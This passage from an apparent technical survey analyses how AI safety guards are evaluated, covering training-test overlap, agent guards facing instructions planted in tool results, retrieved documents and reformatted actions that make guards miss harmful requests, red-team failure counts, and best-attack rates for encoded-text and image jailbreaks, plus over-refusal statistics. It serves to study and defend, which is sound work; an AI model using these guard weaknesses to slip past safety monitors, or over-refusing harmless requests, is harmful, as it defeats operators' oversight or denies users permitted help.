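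Keeping the input the same across formats was harder. The guards with a head received up to 256 tokens of each prompt, but those that generated a verdict received at most 128, because a template had to fit around the prompt. Alderete and colleagues checked the effect on the 1,509 of 1,709 test prompts that fit within both limits, and the differences between formats changed by no more than 0.4 points. The limits matter much more on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests from outside the training data, where 81% of the disguised harmful prompts are longer than 128 tokens and 19% are longer than 256. Comparing a head with a generated verdict on that set therefore changes both the format and how much of the prompt the guard receives. Comparing generated verdicts with and without a reason avoids this problem because both guards have the 128-token limit.

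On the main test, a generated verdict scored only 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than a head, too little to distinguish from chance. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had found a clearer advantage for generating the verdict in guards they built at Anthropic from Claude models, especially in the guard that screens user input. They suggest that generation is closer to what the model learned in pretraining, and that a head adds new weights that may overfit.

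Sharma and colleagues' remaining explanation is that the guard that generates a verdict may benefit from its prompt, which describes the task and the possible answers. The comparison therefore confounds the output format with the instructions. Testing a guard with a head and the same task description would separate the two effects. They nevertheless chose a head for the guard that screens responses, because it can score a reply token by token and stop it partway.

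Another of their experiments changes only the training data. They trained guards with and without synthetic harmless examples on topics such as ordinary chemistry, and both versions included a general pool of harmless text. With thresholds calibrated on harmless queries, the added examples improved attack detection by more than 40%. DecipherGuard's fine-tuning set had no harmless examples.

### When the test resembles the training data

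A guard that has trained on some of the test items can score higher without having learned anything that would help on new ones. If a share *s* of the test items also appeared in training, and the guard's accuracy is *m* on those and *a* on the rest, its score is

$$s\,m + (1 - s)\,a = a + s\,(m - a)$$

and the last term is the inflation. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test items in Aegis 2.0, the public dataset they trained on, had prompts that were also in its training set. Suppose a guard classifies 80% of new prompts correctly and has memorised the training label of every repeated one. If all the labels agreed, the overlap would add 2.2 points, about as much as full fine-tuning's original lead over LoRA. But 34 of the repeated prompts had a different label in the test set, so a memorising guard would get those wrong, and the inflation would be only 0.5 points. Alderete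 and colleagues removed all 219 before scoring.

Overlap between training and test data distorts a comparison most when only one of the guards has trained on the shared items. If both have, as when two training methods use the same dataset, much of the inflation in their scores cancels, although one method may memorise more than the other.

Even after repeated items are removed, test scores can be inflated if the training and test data come from the same sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. On the official test splits of six of these datasets, a probe had an AUROC of 0.997. When Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Six of the 18 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can often infer the label from the style of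 the source. A classifier trained to identify the source from the model's activations was right 96.6% of the time.

The single-label datasets explain only part of the drop, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Some of the drop may also reflect missing knowledge rather than a shortcut, since leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of one type of attack. Either way, a developer who adds training data from the same source as a test should expect a larger gain on that test than on other prompts.

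*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested DataSentinel, a fine-tuned detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input. On its developers' own benchmark, DataSentinel missed no attacks and raised no false alarms. On a new benchmark with more attack techniques, it missed 66.7% of attacks. A breakdown by difficulty gives miss rates of 0%, 55% and 28%, which cannot average 66.7%, so the overall rate and the breakdown must come from different items or settings. In the hardest group, DataSentinel also flagged every harmless prompt.

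DataSentinel's weights were the same on both benchmarks, so the drop came from the test items. They might be unfamiliar to DataSentinel in particular, or harder for any detector. PromptArmor is a partial control because it prompts a general-purpose model instead of fine-tuning a detector. Its miss rate rose only from 3.7% to 8.3%, so greater difficulty alone probably does not explain DataSentinel's failure. But Wang and colleagues also tested four defences that rely on prompt templates, and these missed 88% to 99% of the attacks in the middle group. A sharp drop in detection on new attacks therefore does not prove overfitting in training.

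A detector can also fail a new test because the test measures something the detector wasn't trained to find. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that an injection detector from ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench, and attributes the drop to memorisation. But JailbreakBench's harmful requests are in plain language and contain no injected instructions, so a detector trained only to find injections could miss all of them without having memorised anything.

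Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. However, by the paper's totals, 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything will score higher on the public set for that reason alone.

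Young also reports each guard's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, so one can estimate the block rates on harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 blocked 21% or 22% of the public harmful prompts and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, depending on how it classified the 10 harmless prompts. Its apparent 26-point drop therefore comes almost entirely from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's block rate on harmful prompts did fall, from about 90% on the public ones to between 29% and 36% on the new ones.

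Qwen3Guard may have trained on some of the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the data cannot prove this. Many of the new prompts are also harder, because Young wrote them to make harmful requests look like ordinary business or research. The comparison still shows how much a guard's advantage can depend on the test. Qwen3Guard led Llama Guard 3 by 40 points in accuracy on the public prompts and by 9 on the new ones.

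### What counts as the same input

A new training format often requires a new prompt template, so the guard's input text changes along with its weights. Requiring identical text in every arm would rule out most of the experiments above. In practice, two arms can be treated as having the same input if each guard receives the same definition of harm and, after any shortening, the same part of every item. The rest of the template, such as a mode marker or the word that cues the verdict, counts as part of the training format, but the evaluator should measure its effect.

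The 128-token and 256-token limits break the first condition for long prompts, so the check on shorter prompts was necessary. The custom-policy tests break the second condition for WildGuard, because its template has no place for a policy. WildGuard scored 68.8 on these tests, while Sreedhar and colleagues' label-only guard, which was trained on the same dataset but did receive the policy, scored 84.5. Sreedhar and colleagues take WildGuard's score as a sign of the limits of guards that do not reason, but the missing policy is the more likely cause of the gap, because both guards averaged 83.2 on the ordinary safety tests despite having different base models.

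The rest of the template matters more for some guards than for others. Young ran five guards with seven templates each, without changing any weights. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while the smallest ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. For a guard like ShieldGemma, a new template could produce a larger gain than any of the training methods compared here.

The most direct remedy is to train both arms with the same template, including the task description, even if one arm has a classification head and doesn't need the description. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can run each set of weights with both templates. A guard may do worse with a template it wasn't trained on, so a drop in this test shows that the guard is sensitive to the template but doesn't measure how much the template contributed to the original gain.

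A result may hold only for the kind of text tested, even when both arms receive identical text. Alderete and colleagues changed the spacing and quotation marks around the prompts in eight ways, and full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA on the encoder, at the original learning rates, stayed between 2.0 and 2.2 points. When they put the prompts in capital letters, that lead grew by 4.2 points. On the decoder, LoRA went from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead.

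## Removing and adding context for guards that watch conversations and agents

A guard that watches a conversation or an AI agent can receive several kinds of text at once, and developers differ in which ones they pass on. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill that arrived by email. Before the agent sends the money, the guard could be given any of these:

- the user's request
- earlier turns of the conversation
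- documents that the system retrieved to help with the task
- tool results, such as the text of the email
- the agent's stated reasoning for its next step
- the proposed action, here a payment with an amount and an account number

The action alone rarely shows whether the payment is safe. The account could belong to the electricity company the user wanted to pay, or to an attacker who planted the number in another email to steal the money, and a guard that receives only the payment can't tell which. Adding a field can therefore raise input coverage, much as access to the picture did for requests sent as images. But a guard may not use a field it receives, or may use it in a way that makes its verdicts worse. An evaluator can test for this by removing or editing one field, keeping the weights and the rest of the record the same, and comparing the verdicts.

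### Removing the user's request

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports this test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model prompted to act as a guard. The test used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, messages and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in the tool results. Each step ends with a proposed action labelled safe or unsafe. The guard judged every step three times with the user's request and three times without it, and the verdicts matched in all 3,660 pairs. With or without the request, it caught 97.7% of the unsafe actions and flagged 1.2% of the safe ones.

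The history repeated the request word for word in only 3 steps. In about 60% of the steps, the history or the agent's reasoning contained most of the request's content words. The verdicts also agreed in the other 40%, so this repetition does not fully explain the agreement.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that this guard does not use the request. They add that the result counts against the benchmark, which cannot test whether a guard uses the request if the rest of the record already contains everything a strong guard needs. In AgentDojo, the planted instruction is in the tool results, so a guard can detect an agent following it without the user's request. There was also little room for the request to improve accuracy, because the guard's error rates correspond to only about 8 missed attacks and 10 false alarms in 1,220 steps.

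The point about the benchmark is the stronger of the two, because the same guard did use the request on another benchmark, AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports that the guard caught 83% of the unsafe AgentHarm steps with the request and 76% without it, while false alarms stayed at 17% to 18%. These figures come from single runs, and adding blank space to the input changed 3% to 5% of the verdicts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, perfect agreement on AgentDojo does not mean the guard ignores requests in general.

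Some guards change their verdicts when the request is translated, even though its meaning stays the same. In their study of language, Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the request and left every other field unchanged. ShieldAgent, an agent guard, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when only the spacing changed. For one request about Paris hotels, TS-Guard, another agent guard, blocked 12% of the steps with the original request and 92% with the Turkish translation. Counting changed verdicts therefore shows whether a field affects a guard, but not whether the field gives the guard useful information.

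### Deleting the agent's reasoning

Many agents write a short explanation before each action. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted this explanation from the step under review and kept the request, the history and the action. They also ran a placebo test, adding blank space to the end of the step, which should make no difference. For four of the guards, the table gives the share of AgentDojo verdicts that changed after the deletion, minus the share that changed under the placebo.

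| Guard | Verdicts changed (points above placebo) | False-alarm rate (change in points) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 12.5 | +11.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.7 | +3.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 4.0 | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.4 | −3.2 |

Claude made fewer false alarms without the reasoning and caught as many attacks as before. The researchers' explanation is that the agent's reasoning in AgentDojo often repeats the planted instruction, which can make a harmless step look like part of the attack. The other three guards blocked more safe steps without the reasoning, perhaps because it had explained why an action was legitimate. Gemini and Qwen 3.8 changed by less than one point, and StepGuard, a small guard for agents, did not change at all. The effect of the reasoning thus has to be measured for each guard. (ShieldAgent's input format has no place for the reasoning, so the test did not apply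 to it.)

On AgentHarm, the researchers removed the reasoning from Gemini both with and without the request, which gives a two-by-two table of hit rates:

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| With request | 83% | about 83% |
| Without request | 76% | about 72% |

Deleting the reasoning did not lower the guard's performance when it had the request, but lowered it by 4.4 points when it did not (95% interval 0.9 to 8.4). The benefits of the two fields overlap, like those of the decoder and the fine-tuning in DecipherGuard. An evaluator who removed only the reasoning from the full input would conclude that the reasoning was useless, although it partly makes up for a missing request.

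Demirkiran and Ernstberger interpret this as evidence that the guard infers the agent's intent from its reasoning. The table fits better with a guard that infers intent from either the request or the reasoning, and the request appears to matter more. Removing the request lowers performance by about 7 points when the reasoning is present and about 11 when it is absent. The test may understate the value of the reasoning, because the agent's explanations of earlier steps remained in the history.

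### The same action in another form

A guard can also misjudge a field because of its format, even when it receives every field. Benchmarks usually represent an action as a tool name followed by a structured list of arguments, but coding agents often write the same action as a line of Python or a shell command. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a program to convert each action to these forms, then converted it back to check that the tool and arguments were unchanged.

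Gemini gave the same verdict on every AgentDojo step in both forms. TS-Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 7.8% to 29% when the actions were shell commands. The false-alarm rate rose by 27 percentage points for ShieldAgent, 30 for AgentDoG and 47 for Safiron, a fourth guard for agents. The share of attacks TS-Guard caught also rose, by 6.6 points, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.829, so it had not just become stricter.

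A forty-line parser removes the whole effect by restoring the original format before the guard runs, so the guard receives the same text as before. Like DecipherGuard's decoder, the parser works only for forms its developers anticipated, and it would not handle arbitrary code written by an agent.

Training may help as well. StepGuard, a newer guard from the group behind TS-Guard, was trained on examples that pair the same context with different actions, and its false-alarm rate rose by only 0.3 points with shell commands. But StepGuard also differs from TS-Guard in size and input format, and the researchers say five guards are too few to identify which property protects it.

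### Adding retrieved documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's query before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A guard that screens this longer prompt receives more input for the same query. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful queries, first with each query alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models, prompted to act as guards.

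On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of these changes were from a correct "unsafe" to "safe". Llama Guard 4 was the worst affected: 24% of its verdicts changed, and about 90% of those changes were new misses, so its hit rate fell by roughly 19 points. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes.

She and colleagues also tested guards that judge responses. They kept each response fixed and varied only whether the guard received the documents along with the query. This changed 8.4% of the verdicts. They checked a sample of 150 changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

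The study has no placebo, so some of the changes may be random variation. She and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable but does not always do so. In the study of translated requests, which used the same setting, GPT-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed. But random variation should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so it can't explain why there were more new misses than new catches.

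The documents changed about 14% of the guards' verdicts on 1,569 harmless queries that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Two thirds of the changes corrected "unsafe" to "safe", so the documents made the guards more lenient towards harmful and harmless queries alike, much as a higher threshold would. But a higher threshold would not explain the roughly three in ten changes from "safe" to "unsafe". She and colleagues did not test whether lowering the threshold would restore the original hit rate.

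Telling the guard to ignore the documents helped only a little. It reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five guards that screen queries, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Leaving the documents out would avoid the problem, but the guard would miss any harmful instruction inside them. Screening the query and the documents in separate calls might avoid both problems, but the study did not test this.

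### Testing for shortcuts

Extra context can also give a guard clues to the label that are unrelated to safety. CoSafe, a collection of conversations for testing guards, is an extreme case. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) found in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that every conversation in its positive class, where the user escalates gradually, has three user turns and every conversation in its negative class has one, so counting the turns gives an AUROC of 1.0. A guard given the whole conversation could therefore score far higher on CoSafe than one given only the last message, without being any better at recognising harm. In their own benchmark, Mishra and colleagues gave every conversation eight user turns.

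The existence of a clue does not show that a guard uses it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, set out a test with three levels:

1. **Labels.** Can a crude rule that uses only the clue predict the benchmark's labels?
2. **Association.** Does the guard block more often when the clue is present?
3. **Paired edits.** Does the verdict change when the researchers edit only the clue?

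Many clues pass the first level. A rule that assigns each AgentDojo tool its usual label has an F1 of 0.901, but only 0.495 on a domain it was not built from. AgentDojo also puts planted instructions inside "information" tags. These tags appear in the history of all 352 unsafe steps, but also in 321 of the 868 safe ones.

At the second level, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest association of seven guards. It blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with the tags and 0.4% of those without them. The tags could explain the gap, but the tagged steps also have an actual attack in their history, which may be a good reason for suspicion.

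For the third level, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 tagged steps, half of them safe. In one edit, they changed the tags to read "untrusted external content" and left the enclosed text unchanged. In another, they replaced the tool names with meaningless codes but kept the descriptions. The placebo changed only the layout of the input. They ran each version three times because Haiku can give different answers to identical inputs. They also mixed the order of the calls so that a change in the hosted model over time would affect all versions equally.

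Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only the false alarms changed. The rates below follow from the paper's accuracy figures:

| Version of the step | Safe steps blocked |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Placebo (layout only) | 50% |
| Tags reworded | 36% |
| Tool names replaced by codes | 76% |
| Both edits | 48% |

To correct for the placebo, one subtracts its change from the edit's change. The original rate cancels out:

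$$(P_{\text{edit}} - P_{\text{original}}) - (P_{\text{placebo}} - P_{\text{original}}) = P_{\text{edit}} - P_{\text{placebo}}$$

On the safe steps, this gives −14 points for the tags and +26 for the tool names. Over all 64 steps, the effects are half as large, at −6.8 and +13.0.

Rewording the tags had a much smaller effect than the 74-point association might suggest. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because the edit replaced one warning label with another rather than removing it. Neither edit is perfectly neutral. The new tags state more clearly that the text is untrusted, and a guard might reasonably be warier of a tool with a meaningless name. The researchers therefore claim only that Haiku is sensitive to these edits, not that it relies on a spurious clue.

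The sample is small too. Rewording the tags made Haiku block six safe steps less often and none more often, a split of 6 to 0 (*p* = 0.03 by McNemar's test). For the tool names, the split was 9 to 2 (*p* = 0.07).

Other guards reacted differently. GPT-5.6 Luna had an association of 10.5 points with the tags, but its block rate over the 64 steps changed by 0.0 points when the tags changed and by 1.0 when the tool names did. A compressed copy of TS-Guard changed its verdict on 3 of the 64 steps when the tags changed. So an association at the second level is a reason to run the paired edits, but it can't replace them.

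### Who received what in the AgentDoG comparison

Most published comparisons of guards for agents test finished guards, each with its own input format, rather than removing fields one at a time. In *AgentDoG*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained guards to judge a trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages, actions and tool results. They tested the guards on three benchmarks, including their own, ATBench, which has 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories. A trajectory counts as unsafe if the agent does something unsafe at any step.

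The best version of AgentDoG classified 92.8% of ATBench correctly, while Llama Guard 3 managed 53.3%, barely better than guessing. The appendix shows that the guards received different inputs and also answered different questions:

| Guard | Input | What the guard had to judge | Accuracy | Unsafe trajectories found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (Qwen3-4B) | whole trajectory | any unsafe action | 92.8% | 95.6% |
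| ShieldAgent | whole trajectory | the agent's responses and behaviour | 76.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | conversation template | the last response only | 55.3% | 10.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | conversation template | the last message only | 53.3% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | one exchange at a time | the user's message | 50.9% | 2.8% |

The researchers ran ShieldGemma turn by turn because full trajectories exceeded its limit of 8,192 tokens, and they describe doing this for no other guard. They labelled a trajectory unsafe if ShieldGemma flagged any exchange between user and agent, but they did not count its verdicts on exchanges that began with a tool result. This method could therefore miss an agent that went wrong after reading a poisoned web page. Two other guards, NemoGuard and PolyGuard, have templates that fit only one user message or one request and reply, and the appendix does not explain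 how the researchers fitted a trajectory into them.

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had a different limitation. Their templates accept a whole conversation but request a verdict only on the last message. If an agent leaks a password in the middle of a task and ends with a polite summary, "safe" may be the correct verdict on that summary, but ATBench counts it as a miss. Llama Guard 3 flagged 17 of the 250 unsafe trajectories and raised no false alarms, as one would expect if most of the final messages were harmless.

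The comparison supports the conclusion that an operator who runs these older guards with their standard templates will miss most unsafe behaviour by agents. But it can't show how much of AgentDoG's lead comes from training, because the input, the question and the weights all changed at once.

A cleaner estimate of the training effect is available in the same results. The researchers gave the untrained base models the same prompt and the same trajectories as AgentDoG, so only the weights differ (accuracy in %, before and after training):

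| Base model | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4 → 91.8 | 60.9 → 80.4 | 61.6 → 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 → 91.7 | 58.8 → 79.8 | 59.4 → 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7 → 78.2 | 55.2 → 81.1 | 49.6 → 87.6 |

Training helped every model on every benchmark, by an average of 32 points on ATBench and 22 to 24 on the other two. ATBench uses different tools from the training set but comes from the same data-generating process, which may partly explain its larger gain.

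ShieldAgent is the fairest comparison among the competing guards because it also judges the whole trajectory and has the same base model as the model in the middle row. AgentDoG leads it by 11.4 points on ATBench, 10.7 on R-Judge and only 0.2 on ASSE-Safety. Their prompts still differ, so even these leads are not purely effects of training.

AgentDoG did much worse on AgentDojo in the study of translated requests. With the requests in English, it flagged every unsafe step but also 67% of the safe ones. Some of these false alarms may not be real errors, because AgentDoG evaluates everything up to the current step, while the benchmark labels only the current action. Flagging a safe action because of an earlier unsafe one would therefore count as a false alarm.

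One could measure how much the full trajectory contributes by running AgentDoG and its base model on both the full trajectory and the last exchange alone, with the same question each time. *AgentDoG* reports results for both models, but only on the full trajectory.

### Judging a response together with its conversation

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) made a change of this kind to Sharma and colleagues' earlier pair of guards. The second of those guards judged the response by itself, and a response can look harmless to someone who does not know what it answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced both guards with a single one that judges the response along with the conversation.

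One part of the training was held fixed, since the new guard is the old system's input guard, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, with no extra training for judging responses in context. The thresholds of both systems were also set to refuse 0.1% of a public set of ordinary chats.

The new system judges responses with a larger model than the old one did, as well as with more context. The target also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not expect the new target to matter much, because their earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its guards.

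Paid testers then tried to break each system. They found 13 serious failures of the old system in 695,000 queries and 2 of the new one in 226,000, or 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand queries. The researchers present this as a clear improvement, but there were few failures. If the two systems had the same failure rate and failures were independent, the new system would have 2 or fewer of the 15 failures about one time in four.

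Other evidence also favours the new system. Testers found four attacks that worked on all eight test questions against the old system, after an average of 27 hours each, and only one against the new system, which took 100 hours. The new system also refused less real traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%, so a stricter threshold does not explain the result. Even if the improvement is real, it could come from the added context, the larger model or both. Running the Haiku-based guard on the same responses with and without the conversation would separate the two effects.

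The paper's later systems had similar or lower failure rates and used much less compute. These results can't separate input effects from training effects either, because Sharma and colleagues retrained the guards on newer models and added a probe that takes the target model's activations as input.

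## How averages and leaderboards mix the two causes

The paid testers who attacked Anthropic's two systems chose their own methods, so they did not use the same mix of attacks on both. A different mix can change a guard's total score even if its weights and the kind of input it receives stay the same.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an old guard blocks 90% of harmful requests sent as text and 10% of those sent as images. A new guard blocks 85% and 5%, so it is worse at both. The old guard's test set was half text and half images, and the new guard's is 90% text:

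$$\text{old} = 0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 10 = 50\% \qquad \text{new} = 0.9 \times 85 + 0.1 \times 5 = 77\%$$

The total rises by 27 points. A difference that has one sign in every group and the opposite sign in the total is an example of Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a change between the mix and the rates. Let *w*<sub>k</sub> be the share of group *k* in the old test and *r*<sub>k</sub> the old guard's block rate on that group, and let a prime mark the new values. The change in the total is then

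$$\underbrace{\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,\frac{r_k + r'_k}{2}}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{w_k + w'_k}{2}\,(r'_k - r_k)}_{\text{guard}}$$

In the example, the two parts are

$$\text{mix} = 0.4 \times 87.5 - 0.4 \times 7.5 = +32 \qquad \text{guard} = 0.7 \times (-5) + 0.3 \times (-5) = -5$$

The easier test set added 32 points and the worse guard subtracted 5. Averaging the old and new values treats the two changes alike, as the Shapley values did for DecipherGuard. If both guards had run on the same items, the mix part would be zero, and the total would have fallen by 5 points on either test set.

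### Where a gain sits and what caused it

The decomposition shows which group of items a gain came from, but not what caused it. Suppose a third guard blocks 90% of the text requests and 70% of the image requests on the half-and-half test, for a total of 80%. Its entire 30-point gain over the old guard is in the image group. The developers may have put a text extractor in front of the old guard, or given it access to pictures and trained it on them. Measuring how much the input and the training each contributed still requires the two-by-two design.

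Even when the cause is known, the size of an average gain depends on the mix of cases being averaged. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues add a recovery step before five guards. The target model transcribes any text in an image and restates the request in plain English, and the guard screens the restatement. The guards' weights stay the same, so changes in their block rates come from the input.

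With Qwen2.5-VL as the target, WildGuard's block rate rose from 26% to 54% on five kinds of encoded request sent as text, and from 9% to 70% on six kinds of request rendered as images. The average gain over all eleven kinds is 46 percentage points. If 90% of the test items had been text, the average gain would have been 31 points.

### The average attack and the best attack

Zhang and colleagues sent the same 100 harmful requests through each of the eleven attacks, with five guards and two targets. They tested each guard alone, with recovery, and with recovery plus re-screening, in which the guard also screens the text as it was before the restatement.

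Let *s*<sub>a</sub>(*b*) = 1 if attack *a* gets a harmful answer to request *b*, and 0 if it doesn't. With *A* for the set of attacks and *B* for the set of requests, there are two natural ways to summarise the results:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} s_a(b) \qquad \text{best attack} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\max_{a \in A} s_a(b)$$

The average describes an attacker who picks one of the eleven attacks at random, while the best-attack rate describes an attacker who can try all eleven on each request. The table gives both as percentages for Qwen2.5-VL.

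| Guard | Alone: average | Alone: best attack | With recovery: average | With recovery: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 89 | – | – |
| WildGuard | 19 | 77 | 11 | 68 |
| Qwen3Guard | 19 | 75 | 10 | 68 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 18 | 84 | 11 | 71 |
| ThinkGuard | 20 | 79 | 15 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17 | 66 | 17 | 78 |

For guards alone, the best-attack rate is 3.9 to 4.7 times the average, because different attacks succeed on different requests. With recovery, it is 4.7 to 6.8 times the average. Recovery lowers WildGuard's average by almost half but its best-attack rate by only 9 points, because a request that no longer succeeds as an image may still succeed as encoded text.

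The two measures can move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases each request several times and returns a response that agrees with the majority. Increasing the number of paraphrases from 5 to 10 lowered the average from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the best-attack rate from 81% to 83%. That rise could easily be chance, because only 6 requests newly succeeded while 4 stopped succeeding (*p* = 0.75).

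The Llama Guard 3 results are better evidence. When the researchers added recovery, its average fell from 17.0% to 16.7%, but its best-attack rate rose by 12 points, as 17 requests began to succeed and 5 stopped succeeding. The rise has a *p*-value of 0.017, which isn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the rate also rose in two repeat runs, by 17 and 14 points, and on 100 new requests.

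Adding attacks can never lower the best-attack rate, so its levels are not comparable across different test suites. The rate also accumulates the judge's mistakes. Suppose a defence prevents every harmful answer, but the judge wrongly scores 1% of responses as harmful, with each error independent of the others. The average would be 1% and the best-attack rate about 10%. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the Qwen2.5-VL responses with a more lenient judge, the best-attack rates rose by 0 to 14 points, but the order of the three conditions stayed the same for every guard.

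### Leaving out one attack at a time

A best-attack result can depend heavily on a single attack. Zhang and colleagues compared the conditions for each of the ten pairs of guard and target using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, here 20. They then repeated the analysis eleven times, omitting a different attack each time. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons remained significant.

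| Attacks included | Adding recovery | Adding re-screening |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0 | 8 |
| All except one text encoding, here called C | 9 | 2 |
| All except any other single attack | 0 to 2 | 6 to 8 |

With all eleven attacks included, recovery seems to achieve little and re-screening seems to produce most of the improvement, but excluding C reverses that conclusion. Averaged over the ten pairs, recovery lowered the success rates of nine attacks and left one unchanged, but it raised C's from 36% to 52%. Re-screening then lowered C's to 32%. On Qwen2.5-VL with recovery, C was the only successful attack for 18% to 27% of the requests, so it could cancel improvements against the other ten.

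If attackers can use C, the first row is the relevant one for the operator. The second row is more informative about what recovery does elsewhere, especially for images. When Zhang and colleagues counted only image attacks, recovery gave a significant improvement in 8 of 10 pairs. This held both for the two image attacks that they had when they built the recovery step and for four that they added later. (Counts of significant results can exaggerate a reversal, because a comparison that just misses the threshold counts the same as one with no effect. The size of each effect matters too.)

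The check can also help researchers choose what to fix next. SemanticSmooth does little against most of the attacks, but it lowers C's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 59% to 2%. When the researchers added it to WildGuard with recovery, the best-attack rate fell from 72% to 55% (*p* = 0.005) and over-refusal stayed at 64%. They tested this combination on only one guard and one target.

### Splitting over-refusal

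Over-refusal also has two sources, the guard and the target. Zhang and colleagues measured how many difficult harmless requests each target refuses without a guard, which they call the floor. They subtracted the floor from the total to get the increment the defence adds. The table gives totals in %, with increments in brackets.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (floor) | 25.8 | 59.8 |
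| Llama Guard 3 alone | 29.0 (+3.2) | 59.3 (−0.5) |
| WildGuard alone | 48.2 (+22.3) | 74.8 (+15.0) |
| Llama Guard 3, recovery and re-screening | 35.5 (+9.7) | 63.8 (+4.0) |
| WildGuard, recovery and re-screening | 83.3 (+57.5) | 89.2 (+29.3) |

Llama Guard 3 adds nothing to InternVL3's own refusals, while WildGuard adds 22 points to Qwen2.5-VL's. Yet the pairing with Llama Guard looks worse by total refusal rate, at 59.3% compared with 48.2%. Replacing Llama Guard would not lower the 59.3%, because InternVL3 already refuses at that rate on its own.

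The increment is usually smaller than the guard's block rate, because the guard also blocks harmless requests that the target would have refused anyway. On an earlier set of harmless prompts, WildGuard with recovery blocked 54.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL refused another 10.0%, for a total of 64.0%. Without a guard, the target refused 26.5%. The increment is therefore

$$64.0 - 26.5 = 54.0 - (26.5 - 10.0) = 37.5$$

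WildGuard produced 84% of the refusals, but removing it would eliminate only 59% of them.

That earlier set also led Zhang and colleagues to confuse a change in the input with a change in the mix of categories. It consisted of the benchmark's first 100 prompts, which covered only two of the ten categories because the file is sorted by category. When the researchers switched to a balanced set, WildGuard's over-refusal rose from 48.0% to 77.5%, and the apparent effect of recovery on over-refusal changed from a 14.5-point increase to a 7.7-point decrease. They attributed this reversal to the categories.

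The main cause was the written request mistakenly left in the text field of the harmless image items. With that text removed, WildGuard's over-refusal on the balanced set was 48.2%, and recovery raised it by 14.1 points. The leftover text had changed the total by 29 points, compared with 0.2 points from balancing the categories. The paper's main text corrects the earlier explanation, but its supplement still contains it.

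### What differs between the rows of published comparisons

Zhang and colleagues could check these things because they ran every condition themselves. Comparisons of finished guards are harder to interpret. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on items generated from more than 150 safety policies and compared four versions of Llama Guard. Harsh and colleagues ranked 14 guards by recall. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced by a company that tests AI models in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, compares 15 models.

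| Comparison | Input | Base model | Training data | Policy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
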